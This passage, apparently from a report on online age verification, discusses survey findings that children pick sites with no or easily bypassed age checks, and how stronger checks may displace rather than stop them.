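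Better checks may also send people elsewhere. In the same survey, 37 percent of children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check, and 34 percent had chosen one because its check was easy to get around. A platform that retrains its classifier may therefore record fewer successful fakes partly because the people who made them have left. That still counts as an improvement for the platform, but whether it helps a government keep children away from harmful material depends on where those people went.
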